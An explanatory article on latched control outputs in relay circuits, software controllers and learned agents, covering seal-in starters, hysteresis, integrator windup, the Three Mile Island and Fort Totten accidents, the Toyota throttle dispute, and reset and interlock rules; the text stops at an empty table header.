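# Latched control outputs in learned controllers and AI agents, and the interlocks that prevent them

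## What it means for a control output to latch

A control output latches when it stays at its triggered value after the trigger has gone, until something separate releases it. In most workshops, for example, someone can start a motor by briefly pressing a green button, and it runs until someone presses a red one. Engineers first built this behaviour with relays, which are switches moved by electromagnets, and later wrote the same logic into industrial software. Latching also occurs, sometimes unintentionally, in neural networks trained to drive and in language-model agents, which are programs where a language model chooses one action after another.

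A controller is anything that turns information about a situation into a command. Electropedia's *controlling system* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers both open-loop and closed-loop control. An open-loop controller bases its command on a setting alone, while a closed-loop controller also uses feedback, a measurement of the thing under control. The input is everything that reaches the controller at a given moment, such as button positions, a temperature reading, a camera image, or a page of text.

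"Output" is used less consistently. *Process Control Term Definitions Summary*, a training text for nuclear plant staff, uses it for the actual response of the whole system. The IEC's Electropedia defines *controller output variable* (2013) as the signal that enters the actuator, meaning the valve, heater or motor switch that does the physical work. The IEC sense is more useful here because a command can end while its effect continues.

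A controller's internal state is what it carries from one moment to the next, and its policy is the rule that determines its output from the present input and the internal state. The term "policy" comes from machine learning, but it applies to relay circuits too. A controller with a fixed policy and no internal state always gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot latch on its own. In *The Synthesis of Sequential Switching Circuits*, Huffman (1954) distinguished "combinational" relay circuits, whose output depends only on the present inputs, from "sequential" ones, whose output also depends on past inputs.

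### A test for latching

To apply this definition, a tester starts with the input at rest and the output off, then applies the trigger and checks that the output comes on. Next, the tester returns the input to its earlier value, keeps everything else outside the controller as it was before the trigger, and observes whether the output stays on, and for how long.

In the IEC vocabulary, a monostable relay returns to its previous condition once the energising quantity disappears (Electropedia, *monostable relay*, 2002), while a bistable relay stays changed and needs a further energisation to change again (Electropedia, *bistable relay*, 2002).

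The test has to hold everything else equal because a change in conditions can also change the controller's behaviour. Suppose a heater comes on because a room is cold, and an hour later the controller behaves differently. The room's temperature has changed too, so we can't learn anything about the controller by comparing the two moments until someone restores the original temperature. A policy that picks its actions partly at random has to be tested many times, since one repeated action could be chance.

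How long an output persists matters because every device takes some time to release. Huffman distinguished a relay that is energised (current can flow through its coil) from one that is operated (its contacts have moved), and called the interval between loss of current and return of the contacts the release time. Some designs lengthen that interval on purpose. The All About Circuits textbook chapter *Motor Control Circuits* describes time-delay relays that block a large fan from reversing for several seconds after a stop, while the blades coast down. This delay is not a latch, because it ends after a fixed time without a separate release, though a tester who didn't wait long enough could mistake it for one.

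### The start/stop motor circuit

The standard motor starter has a start button, a stop button and a contactor, which is a heavy relay that connects the motor to its supply. Pressing start sends current through the contactor's coil, which pulls the main contacts shut and runs the motor. The same movement shuts a small auxiliary contact wired in parallel with the start button, so current still reaches the coil after the operator releases the button. Engineers call this a seal-in circuit. As All About Circuits points out, the motor then needs another way to stop, so a normally closed stop button is wired in series with everything else.

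Parallel wiring behaves as OR and series wiring as AND. With M = 1 for a closed contactor and M = 0 for an open one, the whole circuit reduces to one line:

M_next = (Start OR M) AND NOT Stop

| Moment | Start | Stop | M before | M_next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start pressed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Start released | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop pressed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop released | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

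The buttons are in the same positions at "idle" and "start released", but the outputs are opposite. Only M, the internal state, differs between those rows.

A power failure does not appear in the equation, but it has the same effect as pressing the stop button. The coil loses its current, the contactor springs open and M becomes 0. When the supply returns, nobody is pressing start and the auxiliary contact is open, so the motor stays off. The electricians' training text *Power and Control Connections for Across-the-Line Motor Controllers/Starters* calls this no-voltage protection. It contrasts this with no-voltage release, where a pilot switch that stays closed by itself, rather than a seal-in contact, keeps the coil supplied. A motor wired that way also stops in a power cut, but it restarts automatically when the power returns. Automatic restart suits a drainage pump but not a circular saw,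 and the federal workplace-safety agency OSHA (2005) told an enquirer that US rules require it to be prevented on dangerous woodworking machines.

In *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, Shannon (1938) described a relay X that operates when a circuit R closes and then holds, whatever R does, until a circuit S opens. He called this a lock-in circuit and wrote it as X = RX + S. The formula looks wrong to a modern reader because Shannon used 0 for a closed circuit and 1 for an open one, with + for series connection and multiplication for parallel. Negating both sides by De Morgan's theorem gives X′ = (R′ + X′)S′, where the prime means "not". This is the motor equation if X′ means "contactor closed", R′ means "start pressed" and S means "stop pressed", with + as OR and multiplication as AND. In either notation, the same variable appears on both sides. Shannon warned that putting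 such equations into words by his usual rules "leads to confusing sentences", and he gave lock-in circuits separate wording in his translation table.

#### When both buttons are down

A small change in the bracketing gives a different machine:

M_next = Start OR (M AND NOT Stop)

The two equations differ only when both buttons are pressed, in which case the original gives 0 and the variant gives 1. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that replaced relay racks, offer both as ready-made blocks. Lenze's *Bistable function blocks* lists them as SR, in which set is dominant, and RS, in which reset is dominant. CODESYS's *RS (FB)* implements the reset-dominant block with an equation almost identical to the motor equation.

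The difference between set and reset dominance matters when a start button jams in the pressed position. With set dominant, the stop button then does nothing. With reset dominant, the stop button stops the motor only while someone holds it down. On release, the equation gives (1 OR 0) AND 1, so the motor starts again. Reset dominance is clearly the safer choice for a motor, but it does not by itself deal with a start signal that stays on.

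#### A bit that outlives the power

In the relay version, M is the position of a piece of metal held by a current, while in software it is a stored bit, which can survive a loss of power. Rockwell Automation's *Output Latch (OTL)* describes an instruction that sets a bit to true when its condition is true and leaves it alone when the condition turns false. Clearing the bit normally takes a separate unlatch instruction. According to a forum post, *Importance of latch and unlatch logic in PLC ladders*, the bit stays at 1 even if the processor powers down and restarts. A forum post is weak evidence, but AEMC's *Relays Main Parameters* describes similar behavior in hardware, with latching relays whose contacts keep their position through a power cut and return only when current flows through a second coil.

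Other makers, however, choose not to preserve the latched bit through a restart. The software relay in Atlas Copco's *Bistable Relay* goes to False by default after a controller restart, and the output of the set-dominant block in PLCnext is False on its first call. Two programs can therefore use the same equation, pass the latching test in the same way, and differ only after a power loss. If the bit survives and drives a motor directly, the motor can start when power returns, even if nobody is near the button.

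### Hysteresis: the thermostat

A motor starter has separate inputs for on and off. A thermostat has one input, temperature, and still shows dependence on history. Take one that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21:

- if the temperature is below 19, output = on
- if the temperature is above 21, output = off
- otherwise, output = previous output

At 20 degrees, the heating can be on or off, depending on how the room reached that temperature. It is on if the room warmed from 18 degrees and off if the room cooled from 23. This is hysteresis, in which the output depends on past as well as present input and switches on and off at different input values.

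The latching test works here too. If the sensor starts at 20 with the heating off, cools to 18, and then returns to 20, the heating is now on and stays on for as long as the sensor reads 20. The heating turns off only when the reading rises past 21.

The gap protects equipment. With a single threshold, sensor noise pushes the reading back and forth across the line and the relay switches on and off with it, which engineers call chattering. Llamas's *On/Off Control with Hysteresis* gives the example of a sensor wavering between 24.99 and 25.01 degrees around a setting of 25. A wider gap reduces switching but lets the temperature stray further from the setting. For home heating, ndcbe's course notes, *Relay Control*, put the usual margin at half a degree to one degree Fahrenheit on either side of the setting. Llamas's code has a branch for "too cold" and a branch for "too warm" but none for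 the band between them. The relay variable keeps its old value in that band, so a programmer can produce a latch by leaving out a case.

In IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007), Dennis Bernstein distinguished hysteresis from slowness, which are easy to confuse because "hysteresis" comes from a Greek word for lag. A system that is merely slow gives different outputs for rising and falling inputs only while the input is moving, and the difference shrinks to nothing if the input changes slowly enough. In a hysteretic system, the difference remains however slowly the input moves, because for some input values the system has more than one stable state and its history determines which one it settles into. No linear system can behave this way. The same requirement for two stable states, and the same mathematics, apply to trained neural units.

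### Three places where persistence can sit

In the starter and the thermostat, the output persists because of the controller's state, which is a contact's position or a stored value. Resetting that state ends the latch.

An output can also latch through a feedback loop in the surroundings or in the agent's own record. Suppose an automatic door's motion sensor is badly aimed and picks up the movement of the door itself. When a visitor passes, the door moves, the sensor detects that movement, and the controller commands the door to open again. This can happen even if the controller has no memory, because the output produces the input that keeps it on. A written record can have the same effect. At each step, a language-model agent typically receives a transcript of what it has done so far, so its last action is part of its next input, and a model that tends to continue patterns may repeat that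 action.

Finally, the actuator may not release. If a contactor's contacts weld together, the motor keeps running after the controller ends its command. In Huffman's terms, the contactor is operated but no longer energised, a condition that should last only for the release time but here continues indefinitely. A latching relay of the kind AEMC describes stays operated without power by design, so a controller that crashes after switching one on leaves the load running. The coasting fan is different because its command has ended and its contactor has opened, and the blades turn only until friction stops them.

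The test distinguishes these cases. If the command stays on after the experimenter restores the surroundings and the record to what they were, the cause is the controller's state. If the command drops when the experimenter restores them but persists when they are free to change, the cause is a loop. If the command has dropped but the equipment keeps running as if it had not, the actuator is at fault.

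Whether a latch is inside the controller or in a loop outside it depends partly on where one draws the controller's boundary. If the boundary encloses only the contactor's coil, the auxiliary contact is part of an outside loop. The distinction matters because the latch's location determines the remedy. Clearing a memory won't free a welded contact, for example, and installing a new contactor won't correct a badly aimed sensor.

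### Wanted persistence, and the devices that limit it

Latching is useful when an output should stay on after its trigger ends. In an All About Circuits example, a motor runs only while the operator holds a button, until a seal-in contact is added to keep it running after the button is released. Without that contact, someone running a ventilation fan would have to hold the button all day. Shannon's paper describes an electric combination lock in which pressing any wrong button sets off an alarm that only a separate switch can silence. If the alarm didn't latch, it would stop as soon as the intruder released the button and be of little use.

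A latch follows the same logic whether or not its persistence is wanted, so inspecting the circuit alone cannot show which kind it is. The difference is whether the reason for the output still holds. Pressing start on a fan means "run until told otherwise", and that instruction still applies after the button is released. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian means to brake while the pedestrian is there, so an automatic system that keeps braking on an empty road is continuing an action after the reason for it has gone.

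Engineers limit latches with safeguards such as interlocks and permissives. An interlock blocks or stops an action unless stated conditions hold. Electropedia's *interlocking device* (2001) describes hardware that makes one piece of equipment depend on the condition, position or operation of another. For example, in a reversible motor, a contact on the forward contactor keeps the reverse contactor from closing. A permissive is a condition that must be true before an action may start or continue, such as a closed guard.

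Where the permissive enters the logic matters a good deal. Put it inside the latch,

M_next = (Start OR M) AND NOT Stop AND Guard

and opening the guard clears M, so the motor stays off when the guard closes again. Put it after the latch, as Motor = M AND Guard, and opening the guard stops the motor just as promptly, but M is still 1. The motor starts the moment the guard shuts.

A trip is a protective action that puts a system in its safe state, as when an overload relay cuts the coil current of a motor that is drawing too much. A manual reset is a separate, deliberate human action required after a trip before the system may restart, and machine and process standards have detailed rules about it. A trip that requires a manual reset is a latch that holds the safe state. The motor stays off even after it cools and the overload disappears, until someone resets the relay.

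## Stuck outputs in industrial control, from relays to software

Engineers design the seal-in circuit to latch. Equipment can also hold an output when nobody intended it to. The standard textbook example is integrator windup, which can happen without any part breaking.

### Integrator windup

Many industrial controllers are proportional-integral (PI) controllers, which act on the error, the target value minus the measured value. The proportional term is proportional to the present error, while the integral term adds up past errors. The integral term is useful for a leaking tank, for example, which needs a steady inflow even when its level is exactly right. At that level the proportional term is zero, so the integral term has to supply the whole command.

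A valve can only open so far, but the usual design calculation assumes that the actuator can follow any command. Once the valve is fully open, a larger command changes nothing, but the integral keeps growing for as long as the error is positive. When the error changes sign, the valve stays fully open until the integral has shrunk enough to bring the command back within the valve's range, even though the tank is already too full.

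Suppose a tank loses 1 unit of water a minute and its inlet valve can add anything from 0 to 2. Each minute the controller calculates:

I = previous I + 0.5 × error

v = error + I

u = v, limited to the range 0 to 2

next level = level + u − 1

Here v is the command and u is what the valve delivers. The tank starts at level 0 with I = 1, which exactly replaces the leak. An operator then raises the target to 4.

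| Minute | Level | Error | I | Command v | Valve u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | −2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The level reaches its target at minute 4, when the valve should drop to 1. By then I has grown to 6, so the valve stays fully open for three more minutes and the level peaks at 7.

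The controller releases the valve by itself once enough negative error has built up, so this isn't strictly a latch. Unlike a time-delay relay, it holds for a length of time that depends on what happened earlier. Each extra minute with the valve fully open and an error of 4 adds 2 to I. If the water supply failed for an hour, the controller would overshoot for a very long time after the supply came back.

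One cure is clamping, which freezes the integral whenever a change would push the command further past the limit. In the tank, I then stays at 1 while the command runs 5, 4, 3, 2. At minute 4 the error is zero, the command is 1, and the level stops at exactly 4. (It lands so neatly because the numbers are round.)

Back-calculation instead feeds the difference between u and v into the integral, for example by adding 0.5 × (u − v) to I at the end of each minute. In minute 0 this lowers I from 3 to 0.5. The level still reaches 4 at minute 4, but it peaks at 4.125 and then settles. A larger multiplier removes the excess from I faster. With a multiplier of 1, the level never overshoots but takes longer to reach the target.

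Back-calculation needs a value for u, the valve's actual position, which the program here calculates from the valve's known limits. This works as long as the valve moves as commanded. If the valve sticks halfway, the calculated u is wrong, and only a measurement at the valve will reveal the error.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, involved a valve with no such measurement. It was a relief valve at the top of the Unit 2 reactor's pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The valve was meant to open when the pressure got too high and close when the pressure fell.

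At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 lost its normal feedwater, the water that carries heat away through the steam generators. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and, as designed, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The pressure then fell and the control system signalled the valve to close, but the valve stayed open and cooling water escaped through it.

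During the Three Mile Island accident, a control-panel light led operators to believe that an open valve had shut, and the leak went on for more than two hours. The *Report Of The President's Commission* found that the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes and calls the command signal "not an adequate proxy" for one.

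The light was a reliable guide to the valve's position only if relief valves moved as signalled, and there was already evidence that they didn't always. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Safety Evaluation Report* on relief-valve testing refers to several earlier cases in which relief and safety valves had opened at the wrong pressure, failed to open or failed to close again. The NRC didn't know whether the valves were basically unreliable or had not been qualified for the conditions they met. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recognised the problem much sooner than those at Three Mile Island.

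The light was not the only cause of the accident. According to BTW Media, the operators also had other signs of trouble, including unusually hot drain piping, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. The Commission found that they did not heed the other indications. It also faulted the emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve for not stating that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve, a second valve on the same line. The relief valve was also not the only failure. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, identified six potential human, design and mechanical failures, and noted that both auxiliary feedwater lines were out of service when the trouble began.

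In the terms of the latching test, the command had dropped but the actuator had not released, so sending the close signal again could not have helped. The operators stopped the leak by shutting the block valve, about two hours and twenty-two minutes after it started, according to BTW Media.

Afterwards the NRC required plants to test their relief and safety valves and to show the valves' positions in the control room. The NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves* records the display requirement. A position indicator lets operators see when a valve's position doesn't match the command, so they know to close the block valve, although the indicator can't free the stuck valve.

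### The Fort Totten collision, 2009

The automatic train control system on Washington's Metrorail checked electrically whether each stretch of track was empty, using a design that engineers considered fail-safe. On 22 June 2009, near Fort Totten station, the measurement was false, and one train ran into the back of another, killing nine people.

*Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how the railway detects trains. The track is divided into blocks, each with its own track circuit. A transmitter sends a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails at one end of the block, and a receiver picks it up at the other. If the signal arrives with the right strength and code, the equipment energises a relay, which indicates that the block is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels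 and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver. The relay then de-energises, and the block counts as occupied.

The relay can indicate an empty track only while a signal holds it up. A broken wire or a dead transmitter should therefore make it drop and indicate an occupied track, which is the safe state, just as a motor starter drops out in a power cut. This protection can fail if a signal holds the relay up without having travelled through the rails.

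#### A counterfeit signal

The power transistors in the transmitter module were generating parasitic oscillation, which added unwanted pulses to the intended signal. These pulses reached the receiver module through the heat sinks and the metal equipment rack rather than the rails, so a train could not divert them. They occurred only when the transmitter's own signal reached a certain level, so they were synchronised with the proper code. The receiver therefore accepted them as valid and kept the relay energised with a train on the track.

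The relay was not stuck. The NTSB tested it and 14 associated relays, and all met their specifications. It was receiving the wrong input. Unlike the automatic door, the relay was not feeding itself, because the transmitter kept sending regardless of the relay's state. But the signal that indicated a clear track was still coming from the equipment itself.

The trouble at this block began on 17 June, when a crew replaced an impedance bond, a device that connects the equipment to the rails. To get the relay to pick up afterwards, the crew had to raise the transmitter power from 30 to 55 per cent. That was within the design range, but it made the pulses strong enough to hold the relay. In later tests, the block did not lose trains at 30 per cent or at the even higher setting of 60 per cent.

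The NTSB ruled out the new bond as the cause, because the oscillation appeared whichever bond the investigators connected, and also when they replaced the bonds with a simulated load. The history of another block near the station also suggests that the bonds were not at fault. That block repeatedly failed to detect trains through five changes of bond between December 2007 and April 2009, and the problem stopped only when technicians replaced the modules in August 2009.

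#### Five days without a collision

From 17 June until the accident, the block failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. A second safe default prevented injuries during those five days. The system sent speed commands only to trains it could detect, and a train that received no commands braked because its permitted speed defaulted to zero. Most trains had enough momentum to roll into the next block, where the system detected them again and they continued.

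Train 214's operator was driving manually in congested traffic, at about 25 mph where the system would have allowed 45, and the train came to rest entirely inside the faulty block. Train 112, behind it, had stopped correctly when its speed command fell to zero at 4:56:41 p.m. Thirty-nine seconds later, with the system no longer detecting train 214, the command returned to 55 mph. A curve and a fence hid the stationary train until it was too late to stop. The operator of train 112 applied the emergency brake, but her train hit train 214 at an estimated 44 mph or more. When investigators examined the relay, it still indicated that the block was empty, although both trains were standing on it.

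The software that set train speeds used only the present state of the blocks. A train could enter a block and vanish without appearing in the next one, and the calculation would keep no record of it. In this case, a latch that kept a block marked as occupied until the train appeared in the next block would have stopped train 112. The NTSB made a similar recommendation, asking the transit authority to check occupancy data in real time and raise an alert when a train disappeared.

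#### How the fault got past the tests

Technicians tested a track circuit by placing a shunt, a conductor with about the resistance of a train axle, across the rails. They believed that one shunt near the transmitter end was enough for the routine quarterly check, but the faulty block reliably detected a shunt only there. In the NTSB's tests, the block missed a shunt in the middle and detected one at the receiver end only intermittently. The leader of the 17 June crew said that she had tested in three places and that the circuit had passed. The NTSB concluded that properly placed shunts would have exposed the fault.

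There had been warnings. The block was "bobbing", switching between occupied and vacant when no train was there. The maintenance centre opened a work order on 17 June, but nobody acted on it. The control centre's screens showed false occupied and false vacant alarms, but the network produced about 8,000 of those a week and the software cleared them automatically.

Four years earlier, two trains in quick succession had come close to a rear-end collision near Rosslyn station. The operators braked by hand and estimated that they stopped about 50 and 20 feet short of the train ahead. Engineers suspected a short circuit between cables, could not prove it, and replaced every component. When NTSB had the old modules tested in 2009, they showed parasitic oscillation too, and recorded data showed that the system had lost track of trains in that block as far back as 1988. The authority had written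 a better test after Rosslyn, but none of the technicians NTSB interviewed knew about it. NTSB named the authority's failure to make technicians aware of the test as part of the probable cause, along with the faulty modules.

After the collision, the authority devised a test for the oscillation and applied it to 1,482 track circuits. Technicians found the kind of coupling seen at Fort Totten in 82 of them, and in eight it was strong enough to need correction under the authority's own threshold. The NTSB considered adjusting power levels inadequate and recommended removing the whole generation of modules. It also noted that a 1980 analysis of how trains might collide had not examined failures inside the track circuits. Fail-safe design covers only the failures its designers anticipate, and they can easily overlook a fault that produces the same signal as a healthy circuit.

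### Toyota's electronic throttle

Investigators at Fort Totten could reproduce the fault on the equipment from the accident. In the dispute over Toyota's throttle software, no one reproduced the suspected fault on equipment from an accident, but people still cite the case as if more had been proved.

In a car with an electronic throttle, instead of a cable joining the pedal to the engine, a sensor reads the pedal, a computer calculates how far the throttle should open, and a motor moves it. The computer divides its work among programs called tasks. The four-cylinder 2005 Camry had 24, all meant to run continuously, and its operating system kept track of them in a small area of memory.

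If the task that calculates the throttle opening stops running while the code that drives the motor continues, the motor code keeps using the last value it received. The throttle stays where it was, and the pedal no longer has any effect. Engineers sometimes choose this behaviour deliberately and call it hold-last-value, but here it would be an unintended side effect.

#### What the government found

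Reports of Toyotas accelerating unintentionally led to large recalls for floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal and for pedals that stuck. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, brought in NASA engineers to investigate whether electronics could also be responsible. In February 2011, NASA reported that it had found no electronic fault capable of producing the large throttle openings described in reports of high-speed acceleration. NHTSA concluded that the two pedal problems remained the only known defects behind those incidents. NASA cautioned that its failure to find proof of an electronic cause did not mean that one was impossible.

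By the time the Oklahoma trial was under way, Toyota had settled claims for economic loss for about $1.6 billion and had won both injury cases that had reached a jury verdict since the recalls (Claims Journal, 2013). Many of the remaining plaintiffs argued that floor mats and sticky pedals did not explain every case.

#### What the experts told the jury

They included Jean Bookout, who was driving a 2005 Camry when it crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, and the family of her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, who died. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) records one day of testimony in their case against the company.

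The plaintiffs' experts, who had studied the throttle software's source code, testified that a single changed bit in the operating system's memory could stop one task and leave the others running. When they deliberately stopped a task in a test car, the throttle stuck open and the car went past 90 mph. The unintended acceleration lasted about 30 seconds, and no fail-safe acted during that time. They also said that the watchdog, a timer meant to detect a stopped program, might fail to detect that a single task had stopped.

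They also testified that if a driver's foot was already on the brake when the task stopped running, the driver might have to take that foot completely off the pedal before a fail-safe would cut in. Few drivers in a runaway car would think to do that.

Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had shown a software fault in her car. On 24 October 2013 the jury found against the company and awarded $3 million in compensation. The two sides settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, and Toyota said it disagreed with the verdict.

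#### Demonstrated and argued

The experts deliberately caused that task to fail and showed that the throttle can then stay open, and that the car's protections may not close it for a dangerously long time. They argued, but did not demonstrate, that memory errors kill the task on real roads and that one did so in Bookout's car. These claims are hard to prove or disprove because switching off the ignition clears the memory, and the dead task leaves no trace.

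This also means that the 2011 findings and the testimony conflict less than people tend to assume. NASA looked for a fault that would open the throttle and did not find one, while the plaintiffs' experts started from a fault and showed what it would do. A civil jury then decided which explanation of one crash was more likely, a weaker standard than an engineer would want. I think the test supports the mechanism well, but the cause of the crash remains unproven.

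Toyota had meanwhile begun fitting its new cars with brake override, which cuts the throttle when the driver presses both pedals. It is a sensible interlock whatever caused the crashes, because it also deals with a trapped pedal. It helps against a dead task only if it runs where the task's failure can't stop it too.

### Lost messages: hold or zero

A dead task is an extreme case of a common problem, missing commands. When a controller sends commands over a wireless network, some get lost. Until the next command arrives, the actuator can hold the last one it received or apply zero.

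Imer, Yuksel and Basar gave a reason for each way of handling a lost command. Holding the last input is the counterpart of the zero-order hold, the standard way of keeping a signal constant between updates, while setting the input to zero uses the least control energy. They assumed zero in their own analysis. Schenato (2009) compared the two in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* and observed that researchers seemed to favour zero mostly because it simplified the equations. Holding seems intuitively better, since the right command now is probably close to the right command a moment ago.

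His simplest system has one number, x, which measures how far the process is from where it should be:

x_next = a·x + u

Here u is the input the actuator applies. If a is greater than 1, the deviation grows when u is zero. The controller measures x and sends the command L·x, where L is a fixed gain. Each message is lost independently with probability ν. Schenato scored each rule, using the best gain for that rule, by the expected total of w·x² plus a penalty on u², starting from x = 1.

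#### When control effort is free

With no penalty on u, the best gain under the zero rule is −a. One delivered message then takes x straight to 0. A lost message leaves x to grow to a·x. The expected cost S therefore satisfies S = w + ν·a²·S, which gives

S_zero = w / (1 − νa²)

Under the hold rule the best gain is weaker, −(1 − ν)a / (1 + νa), and the cost is

S_hold = w(1 − ν²a²) / (1 − νa²)²

Dividing the second cost by the first gives (1 − ν²a²) / (1 − νa²). This ratio is above 1 whenever some but not all messages are lost, so zero always has the lower cost here. For a = 1.2, w = 1 and half of all messages lost, the costs are about 3.6 for zero and 8.2 for hold.

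A few steps with the gain of −1.2 show why. Starting from x = 1, a delivered message sets u = −1.2 and brings x to 0. If the next two messages are lost, the zero rule keeps x at 0, while the hold rule repeats u = −1.2 and pushes x to −1.2 and then to −2.64. The command was right for one step, but repeating it drives the process away from the target it had already reached. Hold therefore does better with a weaker gain, though a weaker gain makes every correction slower.

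Under either rule, no fixed gain can keep the expected cost finite once ν reaches 1/a², which is about 0.69 for a = 1.2.

#### When control effort is costly

Penalizing u changes the result because the best controller then makes small, gradual corrections, so the last command is usually close to the next one. Schenato found that with a large enough penalty, holding the last command works better at low loss rates, but applying zero still works better near the stability limit, where long runs of lost messages make a held input overshoot.

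The closed-form cost that he prints for the hold rule in this case contains an extra factor of (1 − ν), which does not follow from his own recursion. Working from the recursion instead, with a = 1.2, w = 1 and a penalty of 10 on u², gives these costs:

| Messages lost | Zero | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 41.5 | 45.6 |

The slip therefore does not affect his main finding that neither rule is better in general, but it may shift the boundary between the region where hold performs better and the region where zero does.

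When control effort isn't penalized, zero has a practical advantage. Its best gain, unlike hold's, doesn't depend on the loss rate, so an engineer can set it correctly without knowing how unreliable the network is. If the actuator has some computing power, the controller can also include its next several planned commands in each message. When a message fails to arrive, the actuator uses the command planned for that moment. This requires more bandwidth and computation.

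Zero is still not a safe choice for every machine. In the model, zero means the input at the normal operating point. A zero command closes a throttle, which is usually what a driver would want if the car had stopped responding to the pedal, but the same command to a cooling pump could stop the cooling.

The analysis also assumes that messages keep arriving at some average rate and that losses don't cluster. Real networks lose messages in bursts, a case Schenato left for later work, and a dead task sends no more messages. With a = 1.2 and no further messages, any remaining deviation grows by a fifth at every step under the zero rule, and a held command will almost never cancel that growth. The actuator therefore needs a limit on how long it waits for a message and a safe state to enter when that time runs out.

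## Reset and interlock rules in machine and process safety

A time limit can also protect against failure of the controller itself. Engineers usually provide one with a watchdog, a timer that the program must keep restarting. If the program stops, the timer runs out and either shuts off the outputs or restarts the processor. Watchdogs are meant to guard against failures like the one alleged in the Toyota trial.

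Which faults a watchdog timer detects depends on which part of the program restarts it. Any watchdog will detect a processor that halts completely, but a processor can also lose one task while running the others, or jump to the wrong place in the program and keep executing valid instructions. If a clock interrupt restarts the watchdog, the interrupt may keep firing long after the task that calculates the output has stopped. In a better design, each task sets a flag once per cycle, and the program restarts the watchdog only when every flag is set, then clears them all. Some watchdogs also require a minimum interval between restarts, to detect a program repeating a short loop too quickly. The watchdog needs its own clock, because a shared one could stop along with the processor.

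If the program resumes where it left off after the processor restarts, a motor that stopped for a few milliseconds starts again although nobody has commanded it to.

### When power returns

A seal-in motor starter opens when the power fails, and US federal rules require this behaviour for mechanical power presses, which stamp sheet metal between two dies. In these presses, a motor turns a flywheel, and a clutch connects the flywheel to a slide that carries the upper die. *Mechanical power presses* (Code of Federal Regulations, Title 29, section 1910.217) requires the starter to disconnect the motor if the supply fails, and someone must press start again once the supply is normal. The clutch must also release when it loses its power or air pressure, and it can re-engage only after the supply returns and someone uses the operating controls again. External power holds the brake off, so a power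 cut applies it.

In software, a latched bit can survive a power cut, so a programmer has to add protection against the machine moving when power returns. This is usually a start-up inhibit, which blocks all movement until a person resets it, whatever the outputs were before.

### Emergency stops and manual reset

An emergency stop button stays in after someone hits it, so it is a latch that holds the machine off. If a run command is still present when someone releases the button, the machine could start while that person is next to it. Releasing the button must therefore permit a restart without causing one. On MiR robots, for example, a person has to release every emergency stop button and then press a separate Restart button.

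The same separation applies when a guard or light curtain has stopped a machine. The main international standard here, ISO 13849-1, covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. The rule on manual reset is clause 5.2.2.3 of the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), according to an IBF table that matches old clause numbers to new ones. It was clause 5.2.2 in the previous edition, and that number still appears in product documentation.

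A forum post, *Manual reset function*, reproduces the older clause. After a safeguard stops the machine, the stop has to last until it is safe to restart. Where the risk assessment calls for it, a person must then confirm that restarting is safe by a separate and deliberate act. The reset needs its own hand-operated device, and the control may accept it only if all the safeguards are working. The reset must not start any motion itself, only allow the control to accept a separate start command.

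People press reset to confirm that the area is clear, and press a separate start button to request motion. If one button did both, they would press it to get the machine running and would soon stop checking the area carefully.

The clause also puts the reset device outside the danger zone, with a good view into it, because a guard switch can detect that a gate is shut but not whether someone is behind it. Where no position gives a full view, the clause suggests a second device inside the zone. A worker presses the inside button, walks out, and presses the outside one before a time limit expires. The machine can therefore restart only if someone was in the hidden area shortly beforehand.

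### Resets that respond to an edge

The clause has one more condition, which is that the reset takes effect only when the person lets go of the button. Programmers call this a falling edge, a change in the signal from 1 to 0:

Reset accepted = Reset_previous AND NOT Reset

A control that responded only to the level of the reset signal would treat a jammed button as a permanent reset, and every trip would clear as soon as its cause went away. Responding to a rising edge, from 0 to 1, would fix that, because a jammed button produces only one. But a short circuit that puts voltage on the reset wire also produces a rising edge, and would reset the machine with nobody there. A falling edge requires the signal to appear and then disappear, so a short circuit that persists would not cause a reset.

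Products differ in which signal edge triggers a reset. PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* confirms that the standard specifies a falling edge, but PLCnext's *Reset input* describes a block that uses a rising edge. The block's documentation refers users who need a falling edge to a different block and prohibits connecting the reset input to a constant TRUE.

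Falling-edge detection alone does not catch a button taped down for a whole shift, because removing the tape produces a valid falling edge. A reset block in PLCnext's *Additional signal sequence diagrams* can also monitor how long the signal lasts, so the program can treat an overlong press as a fault.

### Running, tripped, ready

A state machine with three states can implement these rules. It starts in Tripped whenever power returns, and any event not listed in the table leaves the state unchanged. If several events arrive together, a move to Tripped takes priority, then stop.

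| State | Motor | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
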